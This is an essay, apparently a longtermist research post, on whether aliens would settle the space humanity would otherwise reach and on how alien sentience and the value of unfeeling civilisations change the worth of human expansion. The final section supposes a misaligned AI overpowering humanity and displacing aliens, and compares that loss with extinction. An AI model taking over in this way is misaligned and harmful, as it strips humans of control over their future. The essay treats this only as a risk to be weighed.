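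Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, so the copies no longer count. Riché says his hypothesis is then "mostly incorrect", at least for someone who does not accept SIA either. He puts the recovered share below 50% using Cook's starting distribution and below 1% using Finnveden's. With SIA alone, counting each possible civilisation like ours equally, the figure from Cook's graphs is 90%. It falls to 84% when Riché also weights each universe by how much space we would get in it, for the same reason as in the two-universe example.

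### The case that we are alone

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that we should not be surprised to see no sign of aliens. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for how often planets form, how often life starts on them and so on, without accounting for how uncertain those guesses are. If the expected number of other civilisations in the observable universe is equally likely to be a thousand or a thousandth, the average is about 500, but there is still about a 50% chance that we are alone. The real uncertainty is much wider, because nobody knows how hard it is for life to begin. Finnveden's version of their estimate gives the rate at which life starts on a planet a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

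Even a small chance that we are alone can lower r sharply, because in that case we could settle the whole reachable universe and aliens would settle none of it if we did not. Suppose, for illustration, that we give a 90% chance to Finnveden's picture, where we get 5% of the reachable universe and aliens would otherwise settle 0.7 of that share, and a 10% chance to being alone. Our expected share is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5% of the reachable universe. Without us, aliens would settle an expected 0.9 × 5% × 0.7, or 3.15%. So r falls from 0.7 to 3.15/14.5, or about 0.22.

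Similarly, one commenter on Finnveden's essay, who had worked on related questions with Bostrom, broadly accepted its reasoning but thought that much or most of the expected value on the total view could still come from scenarios where we hardly overlap with aliens. Supporters of SIA or evidential decision theory would answer that the 10% is far too high, or that it should count for far less in the decision, because an almost empty universe contains so few observers like us.

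### Space that aliens reach late

Even if r is high, aliens could take a long time to reach some of the space we would have settled. Suppose that aliens two billion light years away set out today at 80% of light speed. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, they would reach the halfway point at the same time as ships that left Earth today at the same speed, so our absence would not delay settlement there. But they would need 2.5 billion years to reach the Milky Way, and the stars near us would go unused until then.

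The wait could be much longer than that. Cook describes the kind of universe that should get the most weight from someone who holds the total view and follows a decision theory that counts copies. In that universe, about 150 expanding civilisations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and it typically takes another 20 billion years before one becomes visible from Earth. Stars like the Sun last only about 10 billion years, but small stars last far longer, and latecomers could still use hydrogen that has not yet formed stars. Riché guesses, very speculatively, that the delay would waste about 6% of the resources, which lowers his estimate from 84% to 79%.

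If humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and settle our space before aliens did. Riché points out that Earth has one or two billion habitable years left, which is long enough for such a species to evolve. Its settlements would not count towards r, which covers only aliens, but they would reduce the value lost through human extinction.

| Source | Main assumption | r |
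|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | Grabby aliens explain why we are early | Near 1 (implied) |
| Riché, from Cook's graphs | Evidential decision theory, weighted by space | 0.84 |
| Finnveden, summary | SIA or a decision theory that counts copies | About 0.7 |
| Finnveden, base case | As above | 0.64 |
| Finnveden, variations | As above, with different timing and speed | 0.49–0.81 |
| Riché, from Cook's starting distribution | Causal decision theory, without SIA | Below 0.5 |
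| Riché, from Finnveden's starting distribution | Causal decision theory, without SIA | Below 0.01 |

Later calculations use r = 0.7 as the running example, which is Finnveden's rounded figure and falls between his base case and Riché's best guess. Readers who reject both SIA and evidential decision theory should use a much lower number, perhaps close to 0.

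## How does the chance that aliens feel nothing change the value of human expansion?

To find the value of human expansion, we have to subtract the value of what aliens would have done with the same space. Humans or their successors would produce an average value of h from a star in the contested region, counting the good minus the bad. If humanity died out and left no expanding AI behind, aliens would eventually take the star with probability r. If they didn't, nobody would use it, and on the total view an unused star has zero value.

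Aliens might use the star for minds that feel, with a value of s, or without any such minds, with a value of n. The chance of the first is p, so a star in alien hands is worth on average

a = p·s + (1 − p)·n

Extinction would leave an expected value of r·a, so human expansion adds

h − r·a

Brauner and Grosse-Holz used an earlier version of this formula. They took the value of expansion by a non-human civilisation, multiplied it by the chance that such expansion happens, and subtracted the result from the value of human expansion. They did not separate aliens who feel from aliens who don't. Separating them shows that raising p by 0.1 changes the gain from human expansion by −0.1·r·(s − n), and raising p from 0 to 1 changes it by −r(s − n).

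In the simplest case, humans and sentient aliens create equal value from a star and unfeeling aliens create none, so h = s = 1 and n = 0. The gain is then 1 − r·p. These three numbers are illustrative, and a civilisation without experience may be worth something. In the table, 0.35 is the working value of p from Soares's odds.

| r | Where r comes from | Gain if p = 1 | Gain if p = 0.35 | Gain if p = 0 |
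|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No aliens ever arrive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | Finnveden, rounded | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.84 | Riché | 0.16 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 | Hanson and colleagues (implied, near 1) | 0 | 0.65 | 1 |

Alien sentience matters most to people who expect aliens to take nearly everything. Lowering p from 1 to 0.35 makes human expansion 2.5 times as valuable with Finnveden's r and 4.4 times as valuable with Riché's. Someone who rejects both the self-indication assumption and evidential decision theory, and so puts r close to 0, can ignore alien sentience.

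Doubts about alien sentience also make the exact value of r less important. If all alien resources go to minds that feel, the difference between Finnveden's and Riché's estimates of r nearly halves the gain, from 0.30 to 0.16. At p = 0.35, the same difference lowers the gain only from 0.76 to 0.71.

Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) quotes a comment by the philosopher William MacAskill, who said one could reasonably give a 90% chance that aliens would settle the solar systems we would otherwise settle, and expect their civilisations to have similar value to ours. Human expansion would then add 0.10 per star. If only aliens who feel have similar value, and the chance that aliens feel, p, is 0.35, it would add about 0.69. Toby Ord replied to MacAskill that he thought it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect,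 which would bring the gain close to 1 whatever aliens are like.

### If our successors feel nothing

Setting h at 1 assumes that human successors use all their resources for minds that feel, but they may not. Bostrom has imagined a society of economic marvels with nobody there to benefit from them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite him for the related worry that advanced technology and unchecked evolutionary pressure could leave a future with little that we would value. The society Bostrom describes could come about gradually, without anyone deciding to end experience. If minds that feel nothing do the same work for less energy, competition would favour whoever switched to them first.

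Let c be the share of human-held resources that goes to minds that feel. If a star used for such minds is worth 1 whoever holds it, and any other star is worth 0, human expansion adds c − r·p, so it is better than extinction only if c is greater than r·p. With r = 0.7 and p = 0.35, the threshold for c is about 0.25. If aliens use everything for minds that feel (p = 1), the threshold rises to 0.7.

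When c is 0, human expansion is worse than extinction by about 0.25 per star, because unfeeling successors would occupy stars that aliens might have filled with feeling minds. This is true even if the successors follow every instruction their makers gave them.

The difference between an Earth with no survivors and one with only non-conscious AI matters for how people define extinction. In 2025 the EA Forum held a debate on whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the future, and defined extinction as the end of intelligent life originating on Earth. One participant put the chance of this happening this century far below 1%, partly because any surviving AI systems would count as life. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, the organiser, Tremlett (2025), replied that the definition should mention sentience or moral value, since a world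 with no humans and many non-conscious AI systems was meant to count as extinction. That seems right if the universe is otherwise empty, because both outcomes are worth nothing. If aliens might come, an Earth with no survivors is better, because it leaves space open to them.

### Doubts that apply to both sides

Many doubts about digital minds apply no matter who builds them. If silicon cannot support experience, neither human nor alien silicon computers can be sentient. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that future agents could create digital minds in vast numbers "if digital sentience is possible at all", which they think is not unlikely. The same condition applies to digital minds created by aliens.

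Suppose all settlers are digital. If digital minds can feel, humans would use 80% of their resources for minds that feel, and aliens would use 40% of theirs. With r = 0.7, human expansion then adds 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.52. The effect of adding a 50% chance that digital minds cannot feel depends on whose minds the doubt applies to.

| Whose digital minds might be unable to feel | Gain per star | Share of human value that aliens would make up |
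|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.52 | 35% |
| Everyone's | 0.26 | 35% |
| Only those aliens build | 0.66 | 17.5% |
| Only those humans build | 0.12 | 70% |

Doubt about whether machines feel anything, if it applies equally to human-built and alien-built ones, halves the gain from human expansion. Aliens would still make up for 35% of the value humans would have produced. That percentage changes only if human-built and alien-built minds differ.

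Biological settlers complicate this less than one might expect. By Bostrom's figures, each star could support about 10²⁵ simulated people or ten billion biological ones. On the total view, a one per cent chance that digital minds can feel therefore adds far more expected value than the certainty that biological minds can. When we compare humans with aliens on that view, we can more or less assume that digital minds can feel, because expansion would create relatively little value if they can't. Doubts that apply to both human and alien digital minds still matter when we compare human expansion with other goals, such as helping people alive today.

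Reasons to treat human-built machines differently from alien-built ones are harder to find. Alien chemistry may be easier or harder to reproduce in a computer than ours, and aliens may build their computers from materials we have never considered. We don't know whether such differences would make alien machines more or less likely to feel, so they give us little reason to expect that human machines are more likely to. The most promising reason for a difference is that we know something about the humans who would build one kind.

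### Does it help that we are sentient?

One of the arguments Riché collects, without endorsing any of them, is that humans are more likely to create a sentient civilisation because we are sentient ourselves. This might work in at least two ways. First, people who enjoy being alive want their descendants to enjoy it too, and many would like to become digital without ceasing to feel. Second, an engineer who copies a human brain closely enough starts from a design that is known to produce feeling. An unfeeling species would have no such design to copy and perhaps no interest in finding one.

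But sentient aliens would have both advantages too, so our sentience only sets us apart from species that feel nothing. Suppose that civilisations with sentient founders, including ours, use 60% of their resources for minds that feel, that civilisations with non-sentient founders use 10%, and that each of these two groups holds half of all alien resources. Then p is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, which happens to equal the working value of 0.35. With r = 0.7, human expansion adds 0.6 − 0.245, or about 0.36 per star. That is 59% of what humans would produce, compared with 76% when we assumed that humans used everything for minds that feel.

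If the founders' sentience doesn't affect whether their successors can feel, our successors are no more likely to feel than the aliens' are. With c and p both at 0.35, human expansion adds 0.35 − 0.245, or about 0.11, which is 30% of the value humans would produce. Aliens would produce the other 70% in our absence, the same share as if everyone on both sides could feel. A low p is therefore a reason to think humans are hard to replace only if c is higher than p.

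The advantage of sentient founders could be small, because it is hard to tell which machines feel. Someone who wants sentient successors but can't recognise them may do little better than someone who doesn't care. Copying brains would be safer, but a company in a hurry may not wait for it. I expect a real advantage only if people learn to tell which machines feel before they hand over most of their resources to machines, or if they keep enough control to correct a mistake later.

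### If unfeeling aliens spread faster

Because p measures resources rather than species, it also depends on how fast each kind of civilisation spreads. Suppose half of all expanding species are sentient, but the unfeeling ones spread twice as fast. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the unfeeling species fill eight times the volume in the same time and hold 8/9 of the resources. Even if the sentient species use everything they have for minds that feel, p is about 0.11, compared with 0.5 if both kinds spread at the same speed. With r = 0.7, human expansion then adds 0.92 instead of 0.65.

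That is an extreme case. Two civilisations that both travel close to the speed of light can't differ much in speed, and the faster one gains no more volume once it runs into neighbours. A species can also expand quickly without giving up experience, by sending simple probes to claim the stars and filling them with feeling minds later. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report Carl Shulman's point that agents who want to create value would be only very slightly worse off in direct competition with agents who care only about expanding. If so, the speed at which a civilisation spreads is weak evidence of how it will use what it holds.

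Averages can also mislead when we do not know what kind of universe we live in. Imagine two equally likely universes with contested regions of the same size. Aliens would take all of the region in the first and 40% of it in the second, so r averages 0.7. The share of their resources that aliens use for minds that feel is 0.6 in one universe and 0.1 in the other, an average of 0.35.

If the higher share is in the first universe, feeling alien minds get an expected (1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1)/2, or 0.32, of the region, and human expansion adds 0.68. If the higher share is in the second, they get (1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6)/2, or 0.17, and human expansion adds 0.83. Multiplying the two averages instead gives a gain of 0.76 in both cases. The formula still works if we calculate p by weighting each universe by the resources aliens would hold there, which makes p about 0.46 in the first case and 0.24 in the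 second.

If unfeeling aliens expanded faster than sentient ones, the result would tend to be the second case, with high recovery and little experience. The self-indication assumption, however, is a reason to expect more experience. It favours universes with more observers like us, who are sentient, so if two universes have equally many expanding civilisations, it favours the one where more of them feel. Anyone who uses this assumption to argue for a high r should also use it to estimate p.

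In the earlier illustration of how common sentient species are, the assumption raises the expected share of sentient species from 0.26 to 0.78. With r = 0.7, this lowers the gain from about 0.82 to a little over 0.45. Soares's odds may already include some of this adjustment, but it would be a mistake to combine a high r from people who accept the assumption with a low p from people who have never applied it.

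### Would sentient aliens do as much good as humans?

All of these calculations give a star the same value whether the minds it is used for are human or alien, as long as they feel. Riché proposes a stronger claim, the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, which holds that humanity's future civilisation would produce about the same expected value per unit of resources as other spacefaring civilisations.

He starts from the principle of mediocrity, which is similar to the Copernican principle that Schwitzgebel and Pober use. If we know nothing about how having human ancestors affects the value a civilisation eventually produces, we should use the same estimate for every civilisation. He also thinks we may know too little about the far future for any difference we can see today to matter much. Finally, he thinks a species may need so many particular traits to reach the stars that the ones that succeed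 resemble each other.

In the formula, the hypothesis is that a is close to h. It covers all alien civilisations, including any that feel nothing, so it is hard to reconcile with a low p. If humans use everything for minds that feel, and if p is 0.35 and n is 0, then sentient aliens would have to produce nearly three times as much value per star as humans to make the averages equal. The hypothesis is easier to believe if our successors are no more likely to feel than those of alien civilisations.

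Riché combines this idea with his view that aliens would take most of our space anyway. He concludes that changing the chance that humanity expands produces little value compared with improving what humanity does if it expands, which he calls the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis. If aliens would otherwise take 84% of the space (r = 0.84) and produce as much value with it as humans would (a = h), human expansion adds only 16% of the value humans would produce. That figure rises to 71% if sentient aliens match humans but only 35% of alien resources go to minds that feel.

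The argument from shared traits gives more support to the claim that aliens would cooperate than to the claim that they would feel anything or be kind. Ants, for example, cooperate extremely well, but few people would take that as a reason to trust them with power. Simon Knutsson has suggested that any species able to colonise space must have learned to cooperate instead of fighting endlessly, and so may be more moral or peaceful than we are. In an exchange that Riché quotes, Brian Tomasik replied that a species could also keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty that does not extend beyond its own group.

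The argument from ignorance is weaker than it looks, because two outcomes can both be very uncertain and still have different expected values. Suppose a civilisation produces 100 units of value if it is guided by aims we would endorse after careful thought, and 1 unit if it isn't. If humans have a 10% chance of being guided by such aims and aliens have a 2% chance, the expected values are 10.9 and about 3. Neither civilisation will probably be guided by those aims, and nobody could predict with confidence which would do better, but the human one has more than three times the expected value. Riché accepts that his hypothesis could be wrong for roughly this reason, if we care about fairly specific values, alien values are more varied than human ones, and we succeed in building a civilisation that acts on ours.

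Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that humans do have such an advantage. They judge futures by our "reflected preferences", those we would have after thinking things through under ideal conditions. They assume that these preferences depend partly on human culture or the structure of the human brain, and so overlap more with our descendants' preferences than with aliens'. Future civilisations will have the power to shape the world to suit themselves, so a modest difference in preferences could have large effects. They think this argument should move people who expect human expansion to be bad more than people who expect it to be good, since the pessimists should expect alien expansion to be even worse.

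The size of the advantage depends on how much more value a civilisation produces when it tries to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz distinguish minds that exist to do a job, and happen to feel, from minds designed to be as happy as possible. They think the second kind could produce orders of magnitude more experience from the same resources. They point out that the human brain uses only about 20% of the body's energy, that only some of this energy supports conscious experience, and that only a fraction of the energy supporting experience goes to the best moments.

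Suppose a star used for happy minds is worth 100 and a star used for feeling workers is worth 1. If humans use 10% of their stars for happy minds and aliens use 1%, with the rest going to feeling workers, humans average 10.9 per star and aliens average 1.99. Everyone on both sides feels, so p is 1, but s is only 18% of h. With r = 0.7, human expansion therefore adds 87% of the value humans would produce.

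Their mathematical version separates two ways in which aliens might fall short of humans. Aliens might produce less good for every unit of bad, or less of both. A low p is an example of the second, since a civilisation with fewer feeling minds has less happiness and less misery. Suppose humans produce 3 units of good and 1 of bad per star, for a net value of 2. If aliens have half that ratio of good to bad and half as much of both together, they produce 1.2 of good and 0.8 of bad, for a net value of 0.4. Halving only the total would leave a net value of 1, and halving only the ratio would leave 0.8, so the worse ratio reduces the value more in this case. If the ratio fell below 1, the alien civilisation would be bad on the whole.

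The weakest step in the argument is the claim that our considered preferences depend on being human. Several people who read an early draft said they expected the preferences they would hold after reflection not to depend on anything specific to humans. For example, someone who values happiness for its own sake might think that any intelligent species could come to value it too. But that person still needs a reason to expect aliens to reflect in that way and then act on their conclusions.

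Their essay also gives a good reason to doubt that human preferences will last. They warn that the values of digital minds could change very fast, because the structure of the brain would no longer constrain them. If that happened everywhere, the descendants of humans and aliens might end up with aims unrelated to those of their ancestors. Riché's hypothesis would then be roughly true of sentient civilisations, though this would be because the human future was worth less than we hoped.

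We can't learn much from human behavior about how humans compare with aliens, because we don't know how a typical spacefaring species behaves. In a passage that Riché quotes, Anthony DiGiovanni points out that humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to other people and partly to animals, but have also committed genocide and built factory farms. He adds that we have only one species to study. Tomasik thinks humans are plausibly more compassionate than a random alternative, because humans value compassion a lot and another species probably values something else more. That is a reasonable argument for putting s somewhat below h, but it doesn't show how far below.

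How well sentient aliens do also determines how much alien sentience matters, because p affects the gain only through r(s − n). With r = 0.7, h = 1 and n = 0, moving p from 0 to 1 lowers the gain from 1 to 0.30 if sentient aliens do as well as humans, to 0.65 if they do half as well, and to 0.87 if they do 18% as well. If s is positive but small, people who hold the total view have little reason to care whether the aliens who would replace us feel anything, because most of the value of human expansion would be lost either way.

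## Could a civilisation without experience still have value?

The calculations so far set n at zero, so a star used only by aliens without feelings counts for no more than an unused star. Zero is right under hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, but the two main rival theories allow a higher value. One holds that a life goes well when its owner gets what it wants, so an unfeeling alien could do well by reaching its goals. The other, objective list theory, holds that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for whoever has them. An unfeeling species that worked out the laws of physics and crossed a galaxy would seem to have at least knowledge and achievement.

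If r = 0.7 and p = 0.35, and humans and sentient aliens both produce a value of 1 per star, then a star held by aliens is worth 0.35 + 0.65n on average. The values of n below are illustrative.

| n | Average value of an alien-held star | Gain from human expansion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

The first row is there because a theory that counts satisfied desires as good should presumably count thwarted ones as bad. In the last row, p does not matter, since a star is worth the same whether or not anyone there feels anything. The forum post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues similarly that if what matters is whether preferences are satisfied, it is not clear that utilitarians should care whether AIs share our aims. The post grants that this argument is much weaker if work on AI alignment makes future beings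 more likely to be conscious.

A higher n also strengthens the case for expansion by human successors who feel nothing. If n is zero, their expansion is worse than extinction by about 0.25 per star. If n is 0.5 for both them and aliens, their expansion is better than extinction by about 0.03 per star. The two outcomes are equally good when n is about 0.45.

### Vulcans and zombies

Hedonism gives the same value to a being with no experience and a being whose experiences are never pleasant or unpleasant. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers thinks these two cases are very different. His "Vulcans" are conscious beings who perceive, think and pursue goals but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. His "zombies" are as much like humans as possible but have no experience.

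Chalmers thinks that killing a Vulcan is roughly as bad as killing a human, and that it would be monstrous to kill one to avoid an hour's drive. He is less sure about zombies. He would save one conscious human rather than five zombies from a runaway trolley, but he doesn't know what to think about a choice between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies.

To support his judgment about Vulcans, Chalmers asks about people whose pleasures and pains are all very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be odd if losing those faint feelings made a huge moral difference. If they matter much less, then people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wide one, which he finds monstrous.

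A hedonist could accept that killing such people is wrong and still say that their lives contain little pleasure. The trolley cases are about how to treat someone who already exists, whereas the value of a star depends on whether such beings make the universe better. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a blog post responding to a talk by Chalmers, tentatively claims that nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for the Vulcan. But it also says we would have strong moral reasons to give Vulcans the capacity for feeling if we could. On this view, Vulcans matter morally, but a galaxy of them may add no value to the universe.

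Vulcans have experiences, so they count towards p. Suppose a fifth of the alien resources counted in p go to minds like theirs. A hedonist should then lower p from 0.35 to 0.28, which raises the gain from 0.76 to 0.80. Someone who thinks Vulcan lives are as good as ours should keep p at 0.35.

The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks only beings that can feel pleasure or displeasure matter morally. He objects that without such feelings nobody has a good reason to do anything, and he compares the Vulcan to a man with a brute urge to turn on every radio he sees. Chalmers replies that Vulcans, unlike this man, might judge that advancing science is important and act on that judgment. He also cites neuroscientists who find that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems and that each can occur without the other.

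That reply makes his view of zombies harder to defend, since a zombie could have the same goals and pursue them in the same way. Chalmers is willing to grant this, but his intuition is that such goals are enough to make a conscious creature matter and not enough to make a zombie matter. His "speculative" explanation is that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being. Knowledge and satisfied desires may then have value of their own, but only in a life that includes some experience. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, agrees that Vulcans are a problem for the view that only good and bad feelings matter, but thinks that trying to explain why consciousness matters could lead some people to grant that zombies matter too.

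### Can anything be good for a being that feels nothing?

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing, whether or not they are conscious. They focus on "language agents", which combine a language model with written records of the agent's observations, desires and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used the answers in its plans.

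Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories of belief and desire, this agent has both. Having beliefs and desires depends, on some theories, on how a being is disposed to act, and on others, on whether it has internal states that represent the world and cause its behaviour. The agent qualifies on both kinds of theory. If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, a successful party would be good for the agent.

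They make a similar case from objective goods. Voyager, an AI agent that plays Minecraft, stores instructions for each new thing it learns to make and uses them to learn harder things. On one version of the objective list theory, a good life for any creature consists in developing the capacities of its kind, and Voyager might do rather well by that standard. They think even hedonism might allow such agents some wellbeing, because many philosophers hold that a sensation is pleasant when its owner wants it or takes pleasure in having it. An agent that tracked how well its desires were being met might have pleasure in something like this sense.

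The argument works better for aliens than for the systems it was written about. A critic can doubt that a sentence in a text file is a real desire, especially when a programmer put it there, but would find it much harder to doubt that a species has goals if it evolved by itself and spent a million years settling a galaxy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly say in passing that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

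Besides showing that beings without experience can have desires, the argument has to show that something can matter in their lives. The usual cases against hedonism do little to support this second claim. In the best-known one, people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them unlimited pleasure but cut them off from the real world. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also use an imaginary philosopher, Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet instead of sensory pleasure, gets it, and seems to have a good life. But Stoicus enjoys his peace and quiet, and anyone in the machine is conscious. These cases suggest that experience isn't the only thing that matters in a conscious life, but they leave open whether anything matters in a life without experience. Chalmers also rejects hedonism because of the machine, yet he still finds it plausible that welfare requires consciousness.

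In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit defends the view that wellbeing requires consciousness. He argues that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini fail to show otherwise, and that their view has stranger implications than the one they reject. One such implication may be that simple programs matter a great deal, since they accept that on many theories much simpler systems than language agents also have beliefs and desires. If satisfied desires are enough for wellbeing, then on the total view one of the best uses of a star might be to run trillions of tiny programs that each want something trivial and get it. Someone who values satisfied desires could avoid this by counting only the desires of complex agents with long-term plans, but would then have to explain why complexity matters.

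Many people who think welfare requires experience may be relying on intuition. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), respondents who took this view said little about the alternatives, such as goals, preferences and objective goods. Better measurements of AI behaviour are unlikely to settle whether they are right. A more recent machine-learning paper, also called *AI Wellbeing*, reports that AI models behave as though some things are good for them and others bad, and that they try to end bad experiences when they can. Its measures of this "functional wellbeing" agree more closely in larger models. Even perfect agreement would show only what the models seek and avoid. Someone who accepts Chalmers's explanation could still say that none of it is good or bad for them.

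### Unconscious brethren

Soares reaches a positive n without claiming that life goes well for unfeeling aliens. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, he divides aliens into "brethren", whose aims are strange to us but whose civilisations we would be right to celebrate, and "squiggle maximizers", who turn galaxies into something close to worthless, such as endless copies of a tiny shape. Either kind could be conscious or unconscious. He guesses that unconscious brethren are the most common of the four combinations, followed by unconscious squiggle maximizers, conscious brethren and conscious squiggle maximizers.

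He finds it plausible that humanity, after careful thought, would strongly prefer a universe of evolved creatures living their lives to an empty one, even if none of the creatures felt anything. They could have an amazing history, a very strange culture and complicated minds, and they might be fascinating to talk to. He leaves open how much we would care about their lack of experience.

Some of these attractions depend on humans being there. Soares thinks much of the value of alien civilisations might come from their dealings with ours, but if humans die out and unfeeling aliens settle space, nobody will be left to find them fascinating. One commenter on his essay imagined a trade in which humans build their computers in a shape the aliens like, and the aliens run their own minds in a way that produces joyful experience. That would make alien-held space far more valuable, but it also requires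 humans to survive. When we estimate what would be lost through human extinction, n should therefore be the value of a civilisation that no feeling being will ever visit. Soares guesses that even this is better than nothing, though he would be much more confident if the aliens could experience it.

Value of this kind may also grow more slowly than the civilisation does. Doubling the number of happy people doubles the amount of happiness, but a second copy of a library adds little to the first. If an unfeeling civilisation's science, art and history are worth 100 in total however far it spreads, they are worth 1 per star across a hundred stars and 0.0001 per star across a million. To keep n high across many galaxies, the aliens would have to keep producing new things worth having.

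### Soares's odds

Soares estimated the odds of different outcomes if a random alien species that had avoided destroying itself with AI arrived tomorrow and used the contested region for its own goals. He gave separate odds for a misaligned AI built by humans. These numbers are as rough as his odds on sentience.

| Outcome | What it means | Aliens (odds) | Aliens (probability) | Misaligned AI (odds) |
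|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 1 | 1% | About 0 |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious, merely human civilisations | 1 | 1% | About 0 |
| Pretty Good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 40 | 43% | About 0 |
| Conscious Meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of experience | 20 | 22% | 1 |
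| Unconscious Meh | In the same range of value, with little or no experience | 25 | 27% | 9 |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty region | 5 | 5% | About 0 |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0 | About 0% | About 0 |

The alien column looks odd given his view that most advanced alien races probably lack sentience. The working value of 0.35 for p, based on his odds, implies that about 65% of species feel nothing. Unconscious Meh gets only 27%, so the other 38 percentage points must be elsewhere in the table.

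Civilisations without experience could be in Pretty Good, whose definition sets a level of value without requiring any experience. If all the utopias, dystopias and Conscious Meh outcomes come from species that feel, they take up about 29 of the 35 points for those species, leaving only 6 for Pretty Good. The remaining 38 points in that row would then come from species that feel nothing. This fits his ranking, which puts unconscious brethren (38%) ahead of unconscious squiggle maximisers (27%). It also fits his remark that he expects most alien-run regions to look "pretty good" or "meh" because most aliens may well be nonsentient.

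Another possibility is that unfeeling species often create minds that feel. The table sorts outcomes by what the region ends up containing, so an unfeeling species that ran a great many feeling workers could belong under Conscious Meh. But more than half of unfeeling species would have to do something like this to explain the whole gap. Soares expects the opposite, since he thinks species that evolved consciousness are far more likely to have goals that involve it. The numbers may also be inconsistent, and he warns that he would probably find inconsistencies if he thought about them longer. The brethren explanation seems the best of the three because he comes close to stating it himself.

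If that is right, Soares thinks a civilisation without any experience can be as good as a region full of fairly happy people. A hedonist would reject this. But n could still be far below 0.5, because he expects humans with well-aligned superintelligence to do enormously better than a region of fairly happy people. He suspects that a region run by aliens would be worth orders of magnitude less than one run by humans, even humans who never got superintelligence. If the average alien-held star were worth 0.01 of a human one, human expansion would add 0.993 per star, and it would hardly matter how he divided that 0.01 between sentient and non-sentient aliens.

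### Why averaging n is not enough

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right might give each theory a probability and average the values of n. If they give 60% to hedonism, where n is 0, and 40% to a theory that counts satisfied desires, where n is 1, the average is 0.4 and the gain from human expansion is about 0.57. This assumes that both theories measure value in the same unit. Setting h at 1 for both treats a human-held star as equally important whichever theory is true, which neither theory implies.

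The choice of unit can change the decision. If human successors would feel nothing, their expansion loses 0.245 per star on hedonism but gains 0.30 on the desire theory. With the same probabilities of 60% for hedonism and 40% for the desire theory, the expected result is 0.6 × (−0.245) + 0.4 × 0.30, or about −0.03, so expansion is slightly worse than extinction. If we decide that a star matters twice as much on the desire theory, the result becomes about +0.09, and expansion is better than extinction even though our assumptions about aliens and machines are the same.

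Chalmers's case of the chicken and the planet of zombies avoids this difficulty by specifying how much a zombie would be worth if it mattered. He says that in practice he would let the chicken die, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies. For a civilisation without experience, we would have to choose that value ourselves, and a large enough value can outweigh everything else. If unfeeling minds need very little energy to satisfy a desire, their stars might be worth a thousand times as much as ours under a desire theory. Giving that theory a probability of only 1%, and hedonism the other 99%, raises the average n to 10, at which point human expansion loses 3.8 per star.

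Acting on whichever theory seems most likely avoids exchange rates. But someone who is 51% confident in hedonism would then treat a galaxy of unfeeling aliens as empty, and after a slight change of mind could value it as much as a galaxy of people.

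## What is lost if a misaligned AI takes space that aliens would have settled?

If a pandemic killed every human, aliens could still settle the space that humans would have settled. If a misaligned AI overpowered humanity and spread through space, it could occupy that space before the aliens arrived. Both catastrophes end human expansion, so if there are no aliens, the loss is the same unless the AI does something valuable or terrible with the space. If there are aliens, the AI could also prevent whatever they would have done there.

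In the forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, a user called Evira imagines one advanced civilisation for every hundred galaxies, each able to reach its own hundred and its neighbours'. A rogue AI from Earth would probably turn our hundred into "paperclips or something of the like" and keep the neighbours out. After a biotechnology or nanotechnology disaster, a neighbour could move in and do something we would value. Evira concludes that preventing AI catastrophes deserves more effort relative to preventing other kinds.

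The argument depends on alien civilisations having value. Evira briefly argues that humans value fun and learning because these helped our ancestors survive, so evolution may have produced them elsewhere too. This is some reason to expect aliens who explore and practise, but it doesn't show that they would enjoy doing so.

A commenter under the post used Finnveden's estimate that aliens would eventually reach about 70% of our space to compare AI takeover with extinction. If we value humans and aliens equally, and a region run by the AI the same as an empty one, preventing takeover is about three times as good as preventing extinction, because extinction loses only the 30% that aliens would never reach, while takeover loses everything. The commenter added that the ratio would be lower if we valued aliens less than humans or gave the AI's future some positive value, and higher if we thought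 that future was worse than nothing.

### The displacement cost

To allow for these differences, let m be the value a misaligned AI produces from a star. If humans die out and leave no AI behind, the same star is worth r·a on average, where a is the average value of a star in alien hands. The displacement cost is the difference:

displacement cost = r·a − m

Extinction loses h − r·a per star and takeover loses h − m, so takeover loses as much as extinction plus the displacement cost. The ratio of the two losses is

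(h − m) / (h − r·a)

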